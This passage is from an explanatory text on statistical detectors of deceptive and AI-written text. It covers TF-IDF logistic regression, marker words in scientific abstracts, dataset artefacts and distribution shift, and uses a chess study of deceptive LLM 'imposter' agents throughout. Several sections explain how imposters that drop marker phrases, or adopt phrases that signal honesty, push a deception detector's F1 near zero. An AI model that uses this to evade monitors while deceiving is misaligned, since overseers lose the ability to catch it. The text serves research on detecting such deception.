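Each x is the value of one feature in the text, each w is that feature's weight, and b is the bias, a constant that plays roughly the same role as the prior log-odds.

The list of x values is the feature vector. In the chess study it has one place for each of the 5,000 bigrams, and most places hold a zero because a message contains only a small fraction of them. The detector reads only the message in which an agent recommends a move after seeing everyone's analysis. The values are TF-IDF scores rather than plain counts. Monroe and colleagues give the common formula:

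TF-IDF = (share of the text that the n-gram makes up) × ln(1 / share of texts that contain it)

If "was initially" occurs once in a message of 100 bigrams, and one message in 20 contains it, its value is 0.01 × ln 20, or 0.030. If "of the" occurs twice in the same message but nine messages in ten contain it, its value is only 0.002.

TF-IDF doesn't use the class labels, so a high value means that a bigram is distinctive of one message, not that it signals deception. Monroe and colleagues tried TF-IDF as a measure of partisanship, treating each party's speeches as a single text. Every word that both parties used scored ln 1, or zero, which left only words that one party had never used. A detector avoids this problem by treating each message as a separate text and using the weights to link bigrams with deception.

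Fitting starts with all the weights at zero, so that every message has a probability of 0.5. The program then goes through the labelled messages and changes each weight by

change in weight = learning rate × (correct label − current probability) × feature value

The correct label is 1 for deceptive and 0 for honest, and the learning rate is a small number that sets the size of each step. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the first text is a positive review with three positive words and two negative ones. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight for positive words rises to 0.15. The weight for negative words also rises, to 0.10, because the review contains some, but later reviews correct this. The procedure reduces the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct label. A probability of 0.70 gives a loss of 0.36, and a probability of 0.30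 gives a loss of 1.2. For logistic regression, the search can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't also the global one.

The error term in the formula prevents double counting. Each time a deceptive message contains "was initially drawn", the weights of both its bigrams go up. As the predicted probability approaches 1, the error approaches zero and both weights stop rising, so the two bigrams split the weight that naive Bayes would have given to each in full. O'Connor (2020), in *Logistic Regression Classifiers*, lists this among the method's advantages and adds that one can therefore include lots of features.

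### Regularisation and class weights

A bigram that occurs only in deceptive messages is also a problem here, because raising its weight always improves the fit to the training data. Jurafsky and Martin warn that such a feature gets a very high weight even if it appeared in only one class by chance. This is overfitting, where a model fits quirks of its training texts that won't recur in new ones.

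Regularisation counters it by adding a penalty for large weights to the loss. The most common form, L2, penalises the sum of the squared weights. A bigram found in two messages can improve the fit only a little, so its weight stays small, while one found in 200 messages can get a large weight despite the penalty. L2 also favours an even split between bigrams that always occur together, because two weights of 1.75 have a smaller sum of squares than one of 3.5 and one of 0. The alternative, L1, penalises the sum of the absolute weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. It is equivalent to a Laplace prior on the weights, which Monroe and colleagues used to shorten their word lists.

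The penalty is also why the second factor in TF-IDF matters. That factor is the same for a given bigram in every message, so without a penalty the fitting could cancel it by rescaling the bigram's weight. A bigram found in most messages has small values, so it would need a large weight to have much influence, and the penalty discourages large weights.

The widely used software library scikit-learn applies regularisation by default, according to its *LogisticRegression* documentation page. A smaller value of the setting C means stronger regularisation. Le Mercier and colleagues used the default value, 1.

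They also used "balanced" class weights, which make errors on the rarer class count for more. The formula, quoted in *question about class_weights in LogisticRegression* (2017), a thread on the scikit-learn mailing list, is

class weight = number of texts / (number of classes × number of texts in the class)

Imposters wrote 3,650 of the 22,104 messages in the main training set, or about one in six, because some games had no imposter. Each imposter message gets a weight of 3.03 and each honest one 0.60, so a missed imposter counts about five times as much as a false alarm of equal confidence. This keeps the detector from scoring well in training by calling nearly everything honest, but it also makes the detector score messages as if half of them were deceptive. In the worked example, an even base rate would raise the total from 3.3 to 4.4 and the probability from 0.96 to 0.99. A balanced classifier's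 output therefore overstates the probability of deception wherever deception is the rarer class.

### A description or a prediction

A list of markers and a set of fitted weights both attach numbers to phrases, but the numbers mean different things. A marker's score compares how common a phrase is in two collections of text, regardless of the other phrases. A fitted weight is what a phrase adds to the prediction *given all the other phrases in the model*. "Initially drawn" may be far more common in deceptive messages and still have a modest weight, because the model assigns some of the weight to the overlapping phrase "was initially". With an L1 penalty, its weight may be zero, and anyone who read the weights as a description of how imposters talk would then miss it. Using a list of markers as a classifier can cause the opposite error, because adding up the scores counts every overlapping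 phrase in full.

Monroe and colleagues object to using classifiers to find partisan words. They say this "gets the data generation process backwards," because a senator's party affects how the senator talks, not the other way around. They add that using a model to guess a senator's party replaces a known fact with an uncertain estimate.

Monroe and colleagues' objection is sound for their purpose, but a detector has to judge messages whose label nobody knows. Inferring a cause from its effects is legitimate, as when a doctor infers measles from a rash without supposing that the rash caused it. Naive Bayes models the words as depending on the class, as they would want, and then uses Bayes' rule to infer the class from the words. Logistic regression estimates the label directly from the words, and Jurafsky and Martin report that such direct methods are often more accurate.

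The inference depends on a stable link between cause and effect. A rash remains a good sign of measles because the disease doesn't change in response to how doctors diagnose it, but an imposter who knows the markers can avoid them.

### Detectors that use language models

Many detectors of AI-written text use a language model's word probabilities instead of phrase counts. The model gives the probability of each word based on the words before it. A word's surprisal is the negative natural logarithm of this probability, about 0.7 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. AI-written text tends to have lower average surprisal, because language models mostly pick words that other language models also rate as likely. Titze and Halvani computed six such statistics with two related models, including how high each actual word ranked among the model's predictions and how much the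 two models' predictions differed. They fed these into a logistic regression with the same penalty setting and class weighting as in the chess study. In the PAN competition, where some of the AI texts had been disguised to look human, their system averaged 0.827 over five measures of performance. Binoculars, a well-known method that compares the predictions of two models, scored 0.818. A plain TF-IDF baseline beat both with 0.856, and the best of the 24 submitted systems reached 0.899.

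Fine-tuning lets a neural network learn its own features. The developer takes a network already trained on a lot of text, adds an output layer for the two classes and trains it further on labelled examples. Baidya and colleagues did this with five networks and got AUROCs of at least 0.994 on in-distribution tests, compared with about 0.91 for detectors based on word probabilities. Fine-tuning takes more computation, and nobody can trace the verdict to particular phrases.

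The ranking may differ for deception. Word probabilities are probably not a useful signal in the chess discussions, because one language model wrote nearly all of the text, both honest and deceptive. Le Mercier and colleagues compared their bigram detector with a fine-tuned network of three billion parameters and with a logistic regression on sentence embeddings, lists of numbers that a network produces to represent a text's meaning. When the training and test strategies came from the same four generations, the bigrams had an F1 of 0.993, the fine-tuned network 0.941 and the embeddings 0.814. They suggest that general-purpose embeddings lose the exact wording that identifies imposters. When they trained the detectors on the first two generations and tested them on the last two, the bigrams did worst.

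## Which words and phrases mark AI-written text?

An n-gram detector of AI-written text works only if language models use some words and phrases much more often than people do. Researchers have looked for these markers mostly in scientific abstracts, because millions are public and dated, which lets them compare word use before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Smaller comparisons cover chat answers and fiction, where the markers are quite different.

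### Excess words in scientific abstracts

Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, took their method from studies of the COVID pandemic that compared the number of deaths with the number expected from earlier years. They did the same for words, using 15.1 million English-language biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024. For each word they found p, the share of 2024 abstracts that contain it, and q, the share one would expect from extending the trend of 2021 and 2022. Two measures compare them:

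excess gap δ = p − q

excess ratio r = p/q

As with the Senate speeches, the difference highlights common words, while the ratio highlights rare ones. "Delves" had a ratio of 28.0, "underscores" 13.8 and "showcasing" 10.7. "Potential" had the largest difference, at 0.052, meaning that the share of abstracts containing it was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected. "Findings" and "crucial" had the next largest differences.

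This method needs no sample of AI-written text, so nobody has to guess which models scientists use or how they prompt them. But it also picks up every other change in vocabulary. In earlier years it found "ebola" and "zika", and in 2021 it found 190 excess words, nearly all of them about the pandemic. Kobak and colleagues therefore sorted the words by hand into content words and style words such as "underscore", which a new disease gives researchers no reason to use more often. Of the 454 excess words in 2024, 379 were style words, and two-thirds of those were verbs.

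Engineering journals show much the same change. In *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants*, Cokyasar (2026) tracked 31 suspected markers in abstracts from a collection of 1.8 million articles. By 2025 they occurred 55.4 times per 10,000 words, compared with 27.0 projected from the 2015–2022 trend. Four other formal expressions ("moreover", "vital", "holistic" and "state-of-the-art") fell below their own trend, so a general drift towards formality can't explain the rise. "Underscore" was 24 times as frequent as projected. "Delve", the most famous marker, rose to only 8.1 occurrences per million words, or roughly one abstract in 650.

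The tone of the abstracts also changed. Words that soften a claim, such as "may", fell 13% below trend, while emphatic words such as "clearly" rose 20% above it. In the bodies of a sample of the articles, markers roughly doubled and emphatic words rose, but softening words held steady. A marker found in abstracts may therefore not apply even to the rest of the same article.

*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) reports that only slightly over a thousand words changed in frequency across 2.5 million full texts, including plain words such as "good" and "happen" that became less common. It calls this negligible beside the tens of millions of different words in the collection. But most of those must be very rare, and a thousand words can be very useful to a detector if some are as common as "potential".

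### Phrases and sentence patterns

Longer n-grams can distinguish between different uses of the same word. *On the Detectability of ChatGPT Content* (2023) lists bigrams typical of abstracts written by GPT, including "a comprehensive", "insights into", "aims to" and "light on". The word "light" might come from a paper on optics, but "light on" is usually part of the phrase "shed light on".

Salnikov and Bonch-Osmolovskaya (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Trigram–Cosine Stylometric Delta*, compared single words with longer sequences on Russian diaries and AI imitations of them, some from models fine-tuned on the diaries of the writer Mikhail Prishvin. The method grouped texts with similar n-gram frequencies, without labels. Trigrams scored about 0.70 and single words 0.53, where 1 is a perfect match to the true groups and 0 is what random grouping would give.

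Fiction has its own markers. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, had several models write 2,000 pieces each from creative writing prompts and divided the frequency of each word, bigram and trigram by its frequency in human writing. In the output of Google's Gemma 3 12B, the name "Elara" was 85,513 times as frequent as in human text. The trigram "heart hammered ribs" was 1,192 times as frequent, and "voice trembling slightly" 731 times. (They removed filler words before counting, so the original was presumably something like "heart hammered against her ribs".)

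These are unadjusted ratios, so they have the same weakness that put "bankruptci" at the top of the Senate list. "Elara" is clearly a marker of AI-written text, but the exact ratios and the ranking of the words are less reliable.

Paech and colleagues also counted sentences of the form "It's not X, it's Y", which some models write 6.3 times as often as people do. A bigram detector catches only fragments of this pattern, because the words that replace X and Y vary.

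### Telling one model from another

Different models overuse different phrases. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected answers to the same prompts from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek, and trained classifiers to identify which model wrote each answer. They used 10,000 texts per model for training and 1,000 for testing. A logistic regression on TF-IDF unigrams and bigrams, similar to the detector in the chess study, was right 85.5% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. A fine-tuned network was right 97.1% of the time.

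The phrases with the largest weights were mostly used for transition or emphasis. ChatGPT's included "such as", "certainly" and "overall", and Claude's included "according to" and "based on". When Sun and colleagues removed the punctuation and shuffled the words of every answer, a network trained on the shuffled text still reached 88.9% accuracy, so most of the signal comes from word choice and little from word order.

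Some of the signal remains when the wording changes. After another model paraphrased the answers, a network trained on the paraphrases identified the original source 91.4% of the time. The figure was 91.8% for translations into Chinese and 58.1% for summaries. Models evidently also differ in what they mention and at what length, and a list of English bigrams would capture little of that difference.

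Paech and colleagues likewise found that lists of overused phrases are similar within a model family but differ between families. AI-written text therefore has several styles, and a detector trained on one learns markers that another may lack. This is one plausible reason why detectors lost accuracy on unfamiliar prompts, models and subjects in *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (Xia, Stańczak and Roth, 2026).

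### Where the markers come from

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Developers then fine-tune this base model on sample conversations and train it further on people's judgments of which of two answers is better. Overuse of certain words could begin at any of these stages, or later, through the instructions the model receives or the decoding method, which picks each next word from the model's probabilities.

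Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, tested several of these explanations. They first looked for words that had spiked in biomedical abstracts since 2020 for no obvious reason, then kept those that ChatGPT also overused when writing abstracts. The second step matters because some words, such as "mash", had risen tenfold even though ChatGPT isn't known to favour them. Twenty-one words, including "delve", met both criteria.

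The training text didn't seem to explain why ChatGPT overuses these words, since it used them far more often than they appear in scientific abstracts, news or Wikipedia. This evidence is indirect, because only OpenAI knows exactly what ChatGPT learned from. Juzek and Ward also checked a popular theory that "delve" comes from the English of the people who rate answers, for instance in Nigeria. They found no variety of English in which the 21 words were especially common. But for most varieties their samples held only about a million words, in which a rare verb might appear just a handful of times, so the test was too weak to rule the theory out.

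They then compared the base and chat versions of Meta's Llama 2, which have the same architecture. Human abstracts and ChatGPT's abstracts were about equally predictable to the base version, but ChatGPT's were clearly more predictable to the chat version. Since the versions differ mainly in their later training, this points to fine-tuning or human preferences as the cause.

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had the base and chat-trained versions of a newer Llama model continue the same 9,853 abstracts. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 occurrences per million words in the base version to 51.4 in the chat-trained version, and "underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9. To test preferences directly, they recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, because AI companies often hire raters in the Global South. Participants saw pairs of abstracts with the same content,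 one with many of the suspect words and one with few, and chose the one with many 52.4% of the time.

Juzek and Ward suggest that even a preference this small could matter if training amplified it over a great many comparisons. But the evidence for the preference is weaker than it appears, because their main test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, although each participant supplied up to 20. A second analysis, which allows for differences between participants and between items, gives the same 0.524. Its published figures imply a standard error of about 0.016, so the preference is only 1.5 standard errors above an even split. In pairs where the wordier version contained "nuanced", the word with the largest increase, participants preferred the other version, possibly because they had learned to recognise "nuanced" as an AI word.

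The decoding method probably contributes little to the words and phrases that mark AI text in current models, although it mattered for GPT-2. Sun and colleagues generated answers from one newer Llama model with four decoding methods and trained a classifier to tell the methods apart. For any pair of methods, the classifier was right at most 59.6% of the time, where chance is 50%.

Prompts affect particular words more than overall style. A system prompt, the standing instructions a company places before every conversation, could in principle ban any phrase. Sun and colleagues tried ordinary prompts that limited answers to 100 words or to plain text, and the accuracy of their classifier for four smaller models fell only from 96.3% to 93.0% with the word limit and 91.4% with plain text. In *Human-LLM Coevolution*, Geng and Trotta (2025) told a model not to use "realm", "pivotal", "intricate"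 or "showcasing" when revising abstracts, and it used them less but didn't stop entirely.

Models can also pick up markers from each other. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned two different base models on the same set of ChatGPT dialogues, and a classifier's accuracy at telling them apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%. When they fine-tuned two copies of one base model, each on a different model's answers, a classifier could tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time. Training on another model's output is common, so phrases typical of one company's model may appear in a competitor's.

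*Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) attributes the "It's not X, it's Y" pattern to marketing copy on the web and, above all, to human raters who reward it. The paper presents this as an inference, because its measurements compare people with finished models and include no base models. Nobody has yet run the decisive comparison between base and finished models.

### Why a corpus can reveal what one text can't

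Suppose a word occurs in 1% of human abstracts and 5% of AI-written ones, and that AI wrote 20,000 of the 100,000 abstracts in a collection. The word should then turn up in 800 human abstracts and 1,000 AI-written ones, or 1.8% of the total. Someone who knows only the 1.8% and the two rates can work backwards:

AI share = (observed rate − human rate) / (AI rate − human rate) = (1.8 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.20

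Chance would shift the count of 1,800 by about 42 either way, which moves the estimated share by about one percentage point. The count of a single word is therefore enough to estimate that the AI share is between roughly 18% and 22%.

For a single abstract, the odds that AI wrote it are 1 to 4 before checking for the word. Finding the word multiplies those odds by five, to 1.25, which gives a probability of 0.56, barely better than a coin toss. If the word is absent, the probability falls from 0.20 to 0.19. Flagging every abstract that contains the word would wrongly flag 800 human-written abstracts and miss 19,000 of the 20,000 written by AI. These errors don't matter for the large collection, because the formula uses only the total count, not which abstracts belong to which group.

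Several markers in one text are stronger evidence than one. Three independent words like this one would raise the probability to about 0.97, but few abstracts contain three, and words that belong to one style are hardly independent. Real marker lists also flag human writing. Before ChatGPT, 33% of Cokyasar's engineering abstracts already contained at least one of the 31 markers, mostly ordinary words such as "significant" and "robust". Afterwards, 54% did. That difference is clear across a million abstracts, but treating a single marker as proof of AI use would have wrongly flagged a third of the abstracts written before ChatGPT.

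*Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024) introduced this kind of estimate for peer reviews at AI conferences, where adjectives like "commendable" had suddenly become common. The method models the word frequencies of a whole collection as a mixture of human and AI text, and does not classify individual reviews. Later work by some of the same researchers estimated that up to 22% of computer science papers were AI-modified by late 2024, according to *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026).

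The weak point in estimating the share of AI-written text is the assumed frequency of marker words in AI text. Geng and Trotta (2024), in *Is ChatGPT Transforming Academics' Writing Style?*, estimated an AI share of about 35% for computer science abstracts in January 2024, while another estimate for early 2024 was 17%. Geng and Trotta based their assumed frequency on GPT-3.5's output for the prompt "revise the following sentences". The true share is lower if scientists' actual use of AI leaves more markers than that, and higher if it leaves fewer.

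Kobak and colleagues avoid this assumption by estimating only a lower bound. The gap between the observed and expected rates equals the AI share multiplied by the difference between the AI rate and the human rate. That difference can't exceed 1, so the gap can't exceed the AI share. In the example above, the bound is only 0.8%, while the true share is 20%. Counting abstracts that contain any word from a set gives a tighter bound. A set of 291 rare style words gave a gap of 13.6 percentage points, and a separate set of ten common ones, including "across", "crucial" and "insights", gave 13.4. From these they concluded that language models had processed at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts.

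| Abstracts | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical | at least 13.5% | – | – |
| Civil and environmental engineering | 15.3% | 26.9% | – |
| Korean-language journals | at least 3.5% | at least 10.5% | at least 16.1% (to August) |

The engineering figures come from *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) and the Korean ones from *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026), which both adapted the excess-word method. Comparing the rows is risky because a low bound can mean either little AI use or careful editing. Kobak and colleagues found bounds of about 5% for British and Australian authors and about 20% for Chinese and South Korean ones. They note that native speakers may use AI tools just as often but be better at noticing and deleting the odd words they produce.

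### Markers age

In March and April 2024, several papers named words that ChatGPT overused. Geng and Trotta tracked these words in 1.3 million abstracts on the preprint server arXiv and found that the use of "delve", "intricate", "realm" and others began to decline almost immediately. The use of "significant", which is too common to arouse suspicion, kept rising. Other researchers had attributed the decline of "delve" to a new model, GPT-4o, which was released in May. Geng and Trotta argue that a new model would have taken longer to affect published abstracts, so authors must have begun removing the words that had been named.

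That argument fits the spring of 2024 better than what followed. In full texts from all fields, 30 of 80 suspected AI terms became less common in 2025, according to *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026). "Showcasing" fell from 5.4% of articles to 3.8%, while "leverage" rose from 7.0% to 10.3%. In Cokyasar's engineering abstracts, combined use of the 31 markers peaked in June 2025 and had dropped by about an eighth by December. From the first half of that year to the second, "crucial" fell 21% and "showcase" 34%, but "robust" rose 32% and "paradigm" 78%. Embarrassment might explain the falls, but it can't explain why other words became more common.

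Changes in the models could explain both. *Beyond Via* (2026) had several models process abstracts and found that all of them strongly favoured "furthermore" except GPT-5 nano, one of the newest. The Korean study found that the markers changed with successive generations of language models, on the same timetable in the Korean abstracts and their English counterparts. Ridicule of "delve" is unlikely to have caused the changes in the Korean words.

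Developers can also remove markers on purpose. Paech and colleagues trained Gemma to avoid up to 8,000 overused patterns, which cut their frequency by 83% to 92% with almost no loss in writing quality. A company that did this before releasing a model would make existing marker lists out of date.

In papers from CHI, a large conference on human-computer interaction, Kosch and colleagues found that published AI markers spiked around 2024 and then faded. The use of the same four-word sequences in different papers began rising in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and returned to its historical level by 2026. Reading ease kept falling. A detector built on the vocabulary of 2024 would have found fewer and fewer markers in these papers, though their authors probably had not stopped using AI.

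People have also begun to use words typical of the models when they speak. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) reports that, in over a million hours of recorded speech, words favoured by ChatGPT became more common after its release. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, noticed a similar increase in words like "significant" in talks at machine learning conferences. Some speakers may be reading from AI-written scripts, but the first study concerns spontaneous speech. Kobak and colleagues expect such borrowing to have a much smaller and slower effect than direct use of the tools.

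Even modest borrowing by human authors would distort the estimates. In the example with 100,000 abstracts, suppose that human authors pick up the word and their rate rises from 1% to 1.4%. The observed rate becomes 2.12%, and an estimate based on the old human rate would put the AI share at 28% instead of 20%. If the models' rate falls from 5% to 3% instead, the estimate drops to 10%. Collecting a million abstracts wouldn't correct either error, because both come from outdated rates rather than chance. The lower bound of Kobak and colleagues still holds if models use the word less, but not if human authors use it more.

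Words that models *avoid* may remain useful as evidence for longer than words they overuse. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) notes that an author can easily find and replace "delve", but that working missing words back into a text naturally is much harder. "Is" and "are", for example, have been declining in arXiv abstracts, which Geng and Trotta attribute to AI revision. However, one more or one fewer "is" in a single abstract is very weak evidence of AI use.

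## Why can the same detector score near 1 and then near 0?

An n-gram detector learns whatever wording separates the two classes in its training texts. New texts from the same process contain the same wording, so the detector scores near 1 on them. If the writers then drop that wording, the detector loses almost all the evidence it relies on. Training does not favor lasting signs of deception over accidental differences in how the texts were produced, and testing on more texts of the same kind can't show which of the two the detector learned.

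### Where the high score comes from

Many of the phrases that gave away the chess imposters came from the experimenters' instructions. Le Mercier and colleagues assembled each imposter's prompt from interchangeable parts. One part had the imposter begin with "I was initially convinced by", and another supplied "In my experience with similar structures". At least four of the eight phrases they later banned from imposters' recommendations came from parts like these. Honest agents had a different prompt, so they had little reason to use the same phrases.

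A detector can get a near-perfect score from a few phrases that deceptive messages share. Suppose these marker phrases occur independently, with an average of five per deceptive message and 0.01 per honest message. The number per message then follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events, so e^(−5), or 0.7%, of deceptive messages contain no marker, and about 1% of honest messages contain one. A program that flags every message with a marker, using no information about chess or anybody's intentions, would catch 99.3% of the deceptive messages. With 100 deceptive and 300 honest messages, it would raise about three false alarms and reach an F1 of 0.98.

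Real markers aren't independent. One prompt may produce a cluster of them and another hardly any, so more messages will have none than the Poisson model predicts. But even if 3% of the deceptive messages had no marker, F1 would still be 0.97.

A detector can score near 1 on strategies it has never seen if their wording is familiar. Le Mercier and colleagues tested the bigram detector on a mixture of all four generations, with no strategy occurring in both the training and the test messages, and it scored 0.993. But each strategy combined up to ten settings, each with at most ten possible values, and each value stood for a fixed piece of the prompt. Most of the test strategies were therefore new combinations of old pieces, and the imposters who followed them kept using familiar phrases. To test the detector on new wording, one would have to reserve some pieces for the test strategies.

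### Artefacts and shortcuts

A dataset artefact is a pattern that predicts the label only because of how people made or collected the data. A well-known case comes from SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for testing whether programs can draw inferences. Crowd workers read a photo caption and wrote three sentences about it: one that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. The program has to work out how each sentence relates to its caption.

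In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a classifier on the words and bigrams of the workers' sentences, without the captions. Judging whether a sentence follows from a caption requires reading the caption, yet the classifier was right 67.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label.

The workers habitually used certain words in the false sentences, such as "nobody" and "no". They also used "sleeping", which contradicts any activity, and "cat", probably because so many of the photos showed dogs. The instructions influenced their wording too. The example in the instructions turned "Two dogs are running through a field" into "There are animals outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" became two of the strongest markers of a true sentence. The imposters' prompts influenced the wording of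 their messages in the same way, but more directly.

More powerful classifiers also benefited from these artefacts. Gururangan and colleagues tested three neural networks that read both sentences. The best was right on 86.5% of all pairs, but on 93.4% of those the caption-blind classifier had got right and 72.7% of the others. Deleting the easy examples would not solve the problem, because if all false sentences with "no" were removed, the word would occur mostly in the other two classes and become a marker for them.

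Language models also produce artefacts like this. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) repeated the experiment with sentences written by language models, and found that classifiers that never saw the caption, including naive Bayes on single words, again did well. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences did much better on other models' sentences than on the human-written ones in SNLI. A test on a second model's text may therefore be less independent of the training data than it appears.

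Collecting more data doesn't remove an artefact. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, show why with a simple model of biased collection. Suppose "amazing" is equally common in positive and negative film reviews, but whoever assembles the dataset rejects a negative review containing the word with probability r and draws another review instead. Among the reviews with "amazing" that end up in the dataset, the share of positive ones is

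share positive = 1 / (2 − r)

If r is 0.1, the share is 0.526 instead of 0.5. With 100 such reviews, the difference is only half a standard error, and nobody would notice it. With 10,000, it is more than five standard errors, so the same bias looks like a well-established fact.

Gardner and colleagues argue that in any task that requires understanding language, every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious, because a competent reader judges the whole text. But they concede that a system for sorting actual film reviews benefits from using the word "amazing". Similarly, in deception detection, a phrase from the imposters' prompt is an excellent sign of an imposter, but only while imposters receive that prompt.

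Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a rule that works on new data of the same kind as the training data (in-distribution data) but fails on data of a different kind. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network could have used shape, size or position, and it used position. When they moved the objects around, its accuracy fell to chance. All three rules give the right answers on in-distribution data, so testing on such data can't show which rule a network has learned.

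They also describe a program that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise each hospital, for instance from a metal token visible in the scan, and had learned how common pneumonia was there. The token indicated where a scan came from but almost nothing about the patient's lungs. The phrase "was initially" similarly indicates which prompt an agent received.

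Logistic regression can make this worse because its weights almost stop growing once the predictions are nearly right. If a stock phrase from the prompt is enough to make them nearly right, a weaker feature that would still work after a change of prompt ends up with little weight.

### What can change between training and use

Let x be a text's features, such as its bigram counts, and y its label. Statisticians sort distribution shifts into several kinds according to which probabilities change.

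| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x), how common different texts are | P(y given x), how likely a given text is to be deceptive |
| Base-rate shift | P(y), how common deception is | P(x given y), how each class writes |
| Concept shift | P(y given x) | nothing in particular |

**Covariate shift** occurs when the subject changes but the meaning of the words doesn't. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) studied it in *A theory of learning from different domains*, using linear classifiers on the unigrams and bigrams of Amazon reviews, a method similar to the detector in the chess study. One reviewer praises a novel's "heartwrenching" plot, and another returns a deep fryer because of its "defective" lid. A classifier trained on book reviews lacks weights for many of the words that matter in fryer reviews, so it scores them less decisively,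 though what it has learned probably isn't wrong for fryers. Ben-David and colleagues think a single good classifier for all the products probably exists, but that reviews of one product don't contain enough information to find it.

**Base-rate shift** changes precision but not recall or the false positive rate. The detector with a recall of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.01, whose F1 was 0.93 when one message in four was deceptive, would score 0.68 with 75 honest messages for each deceptive one. That is a considerable drop, but nowhere near 0.017. To get that low through the base rate alone, this detector would need about 10,400 honest messages for every deceptive one. The chess messages had roughly three. (A base-rate shift does also change P(y given x), but only by moving the correct log-odds of every message by the same amount, so the weights of the phrases remain right.)

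**Concept shift** makes the detector's weights wrong. In the Poisson example, if one message in four is deceptive, only 0.2% of the messages without a marker are deceptive, because almost every deceptive message has one, so passing them is correct. Now suppose the imposters cut their use of markers from an average of five per message to 0.02. Then 25% of the messages without a marker are deceptive. A detector that counts only markers gives these messages the same score as before, but the correct probability of deception is more than a hundred times higher.

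The type of shift can depend on the detector's features. A detector that counts only the old markers faces concept shift when imposters drop them. In the same messages, a detector that counts thousands of other bigrams may find differences that identify imposters both before and after the change.

### Markers that vanish and markers that change sides

The chess message about the rook and the knight had a log-odds total of 3.3, or a 0.96 probability of deception. If the imposter makes the same recommendation without "was initially" and "deserves more", only the base rate of −1.10 and the −1.2 for "now recommend" remain. The total falls to −2.3 and the probability to 0.09, so the message passes as honest even though the advice is just as bad.

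For a collection of messages, the score doesn't fall in proportion to the number of markers. The figures below assume the same 100 deceptive and 300 honest messages as before, with three false alarms in each case.

| Markers per deceptive message | Share of deceptive messages caught | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.98 |
| 2 | 86.5% | 0.91 |
| 1 | 63.2% | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 39.3% | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 0.17 |
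| 0.02 | 2.0% | 0.04 |

F1 stays above 0.9 even when imposters drop 60% of their markers, going from an average of five per message to two, because the detector needs only one marker to flag a message. Once the average falls below one, further cuts reduce the number of messages caught almost proportionally. At 0.02 markers per message, the detector catches 2% of the imposters' messages, so its F1 could not exceed 0.04 even with no false alarms.

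The detector's score falls further when imposters adopt phrases that used to mark honest messages than when they only drop phrases that marked deception. A message that loses its markers of deception looks like any honest message without markers, but the detector counts an adopted phrase as evidence of honesty. Le Mercier and colleagues required fourth-generation imposters to use at least three phrases from a list that included "I now recommend". If each of three such phrases had a weight of −1.2, the total would be −4.7 and the probability of deception would be 0.009, lower than for most honest agents.

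A phrase's correct weight may even change sign when the text changes. If imposters come to use "now recommend" twice as often as honest agents do, its log-odds weight should be about +0.7. The detector still uses the −1.2 it learned in training, because its weights aren't updated afterward.

Le Mercier and colleagues conclude that by the fourth generation their detector's bigram weights pointed in the wrong direction. They cite a test in which message length alone had an F1 of 0.692, since later imposters wrote longer messages, and adding the bigrams reduced it to 0.385. But this result doesn't prove their conclusion. The bigrams had separated the classes almost perfectly in training, so the combined detector could fit that data while giving length little weight. It could then have done badly on the later messages even if the old markers had merely vanished. The instruction to imposters is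 better evidence that the bigrams came to indicate the opposite class, because it forced imposters to use phrases chosen for sounding honest.

### What an F1 of 0.017 means exactly

One can work backwards from an F1 to the number of imposters caught. The fourth generation has 928 imposter messages. Assume three honest messages for each, or 2,784, which is close to the ratio in the chess study's test set. If the detector catches c imposter messages and raises f false alarms, then

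F1 = 2c / (c + f + 928)

An F1 of 0.017 means the detector caught between 8 and 32 of the 928 deceptive messages, or 0.9% to 3.4%. It caught 8 if it raised no false alarms and 32 if it flagged all 2,784 honest messages. The second case is hard to believe, because the detector would also have missed nearly every deceptive message. If it wrongly flagged 1% of the honest messages, it caught 8.

A score this low is consistent with random guessing. A program that flagged 0.9% of all messages at random would also get an F1 of about 0.017, catching about 8 imposter messages and raising about 25 false alarms. The F1 therefore can't show whether the imposters' messages scored slightly higher than the honest ones, about the same or lower.

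### Why AUROC can fall less

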